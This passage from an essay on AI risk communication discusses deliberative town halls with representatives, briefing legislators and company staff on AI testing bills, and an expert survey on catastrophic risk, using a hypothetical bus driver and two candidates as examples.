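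Panels might have more influence if they included someone who votes on the law. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) drew on nineteen years of experiments with deliberative town halls, in which constituents discuss a policy with their own representative. After the election, the winner of the race between Hall and Moreno could hold a town hall on AI testing before Congress voted, and the bus driver might take part.

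### Writing for officials and company staff

Officials and company employees already face decisions that could affect the risk directly. A legislator has to vote on a testing bill, and an engineer may have to decide whether to report a worrying test result. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted held developers and governments mainly responsible. In 18 of the 24 areas of risk, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which the study defines broadly, within five years if current trends continue.

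Some legislators are looking for this kind of information. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting where Representative Eli Crane asked a panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". One panellist answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us". A legislator deciding on a testing bill would need to know more, such as how often tests miss a dangerous ability, who would run them, and what would happen to a model that failed. Researchers could reuse most of the bus driver's influence diagram for legislators, starting from the law instead of the vote and adding much more detail.

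An hour spent on such a briefing will often reduce the risk more than an hour spent on a leaflet for the public, because one legislator's vote on a bill is much more likely to be decisive than one citizen's vote in an election. But legislators may ignore advice that would lose them votes, and employees may be fired for following the advice they get. Experts can tell officials what a test is likely to catch, but not how much delay the public would accept for a lower risk. Voters like the bus driver can help decide that, but only if they know what Hall and Moreno would do.
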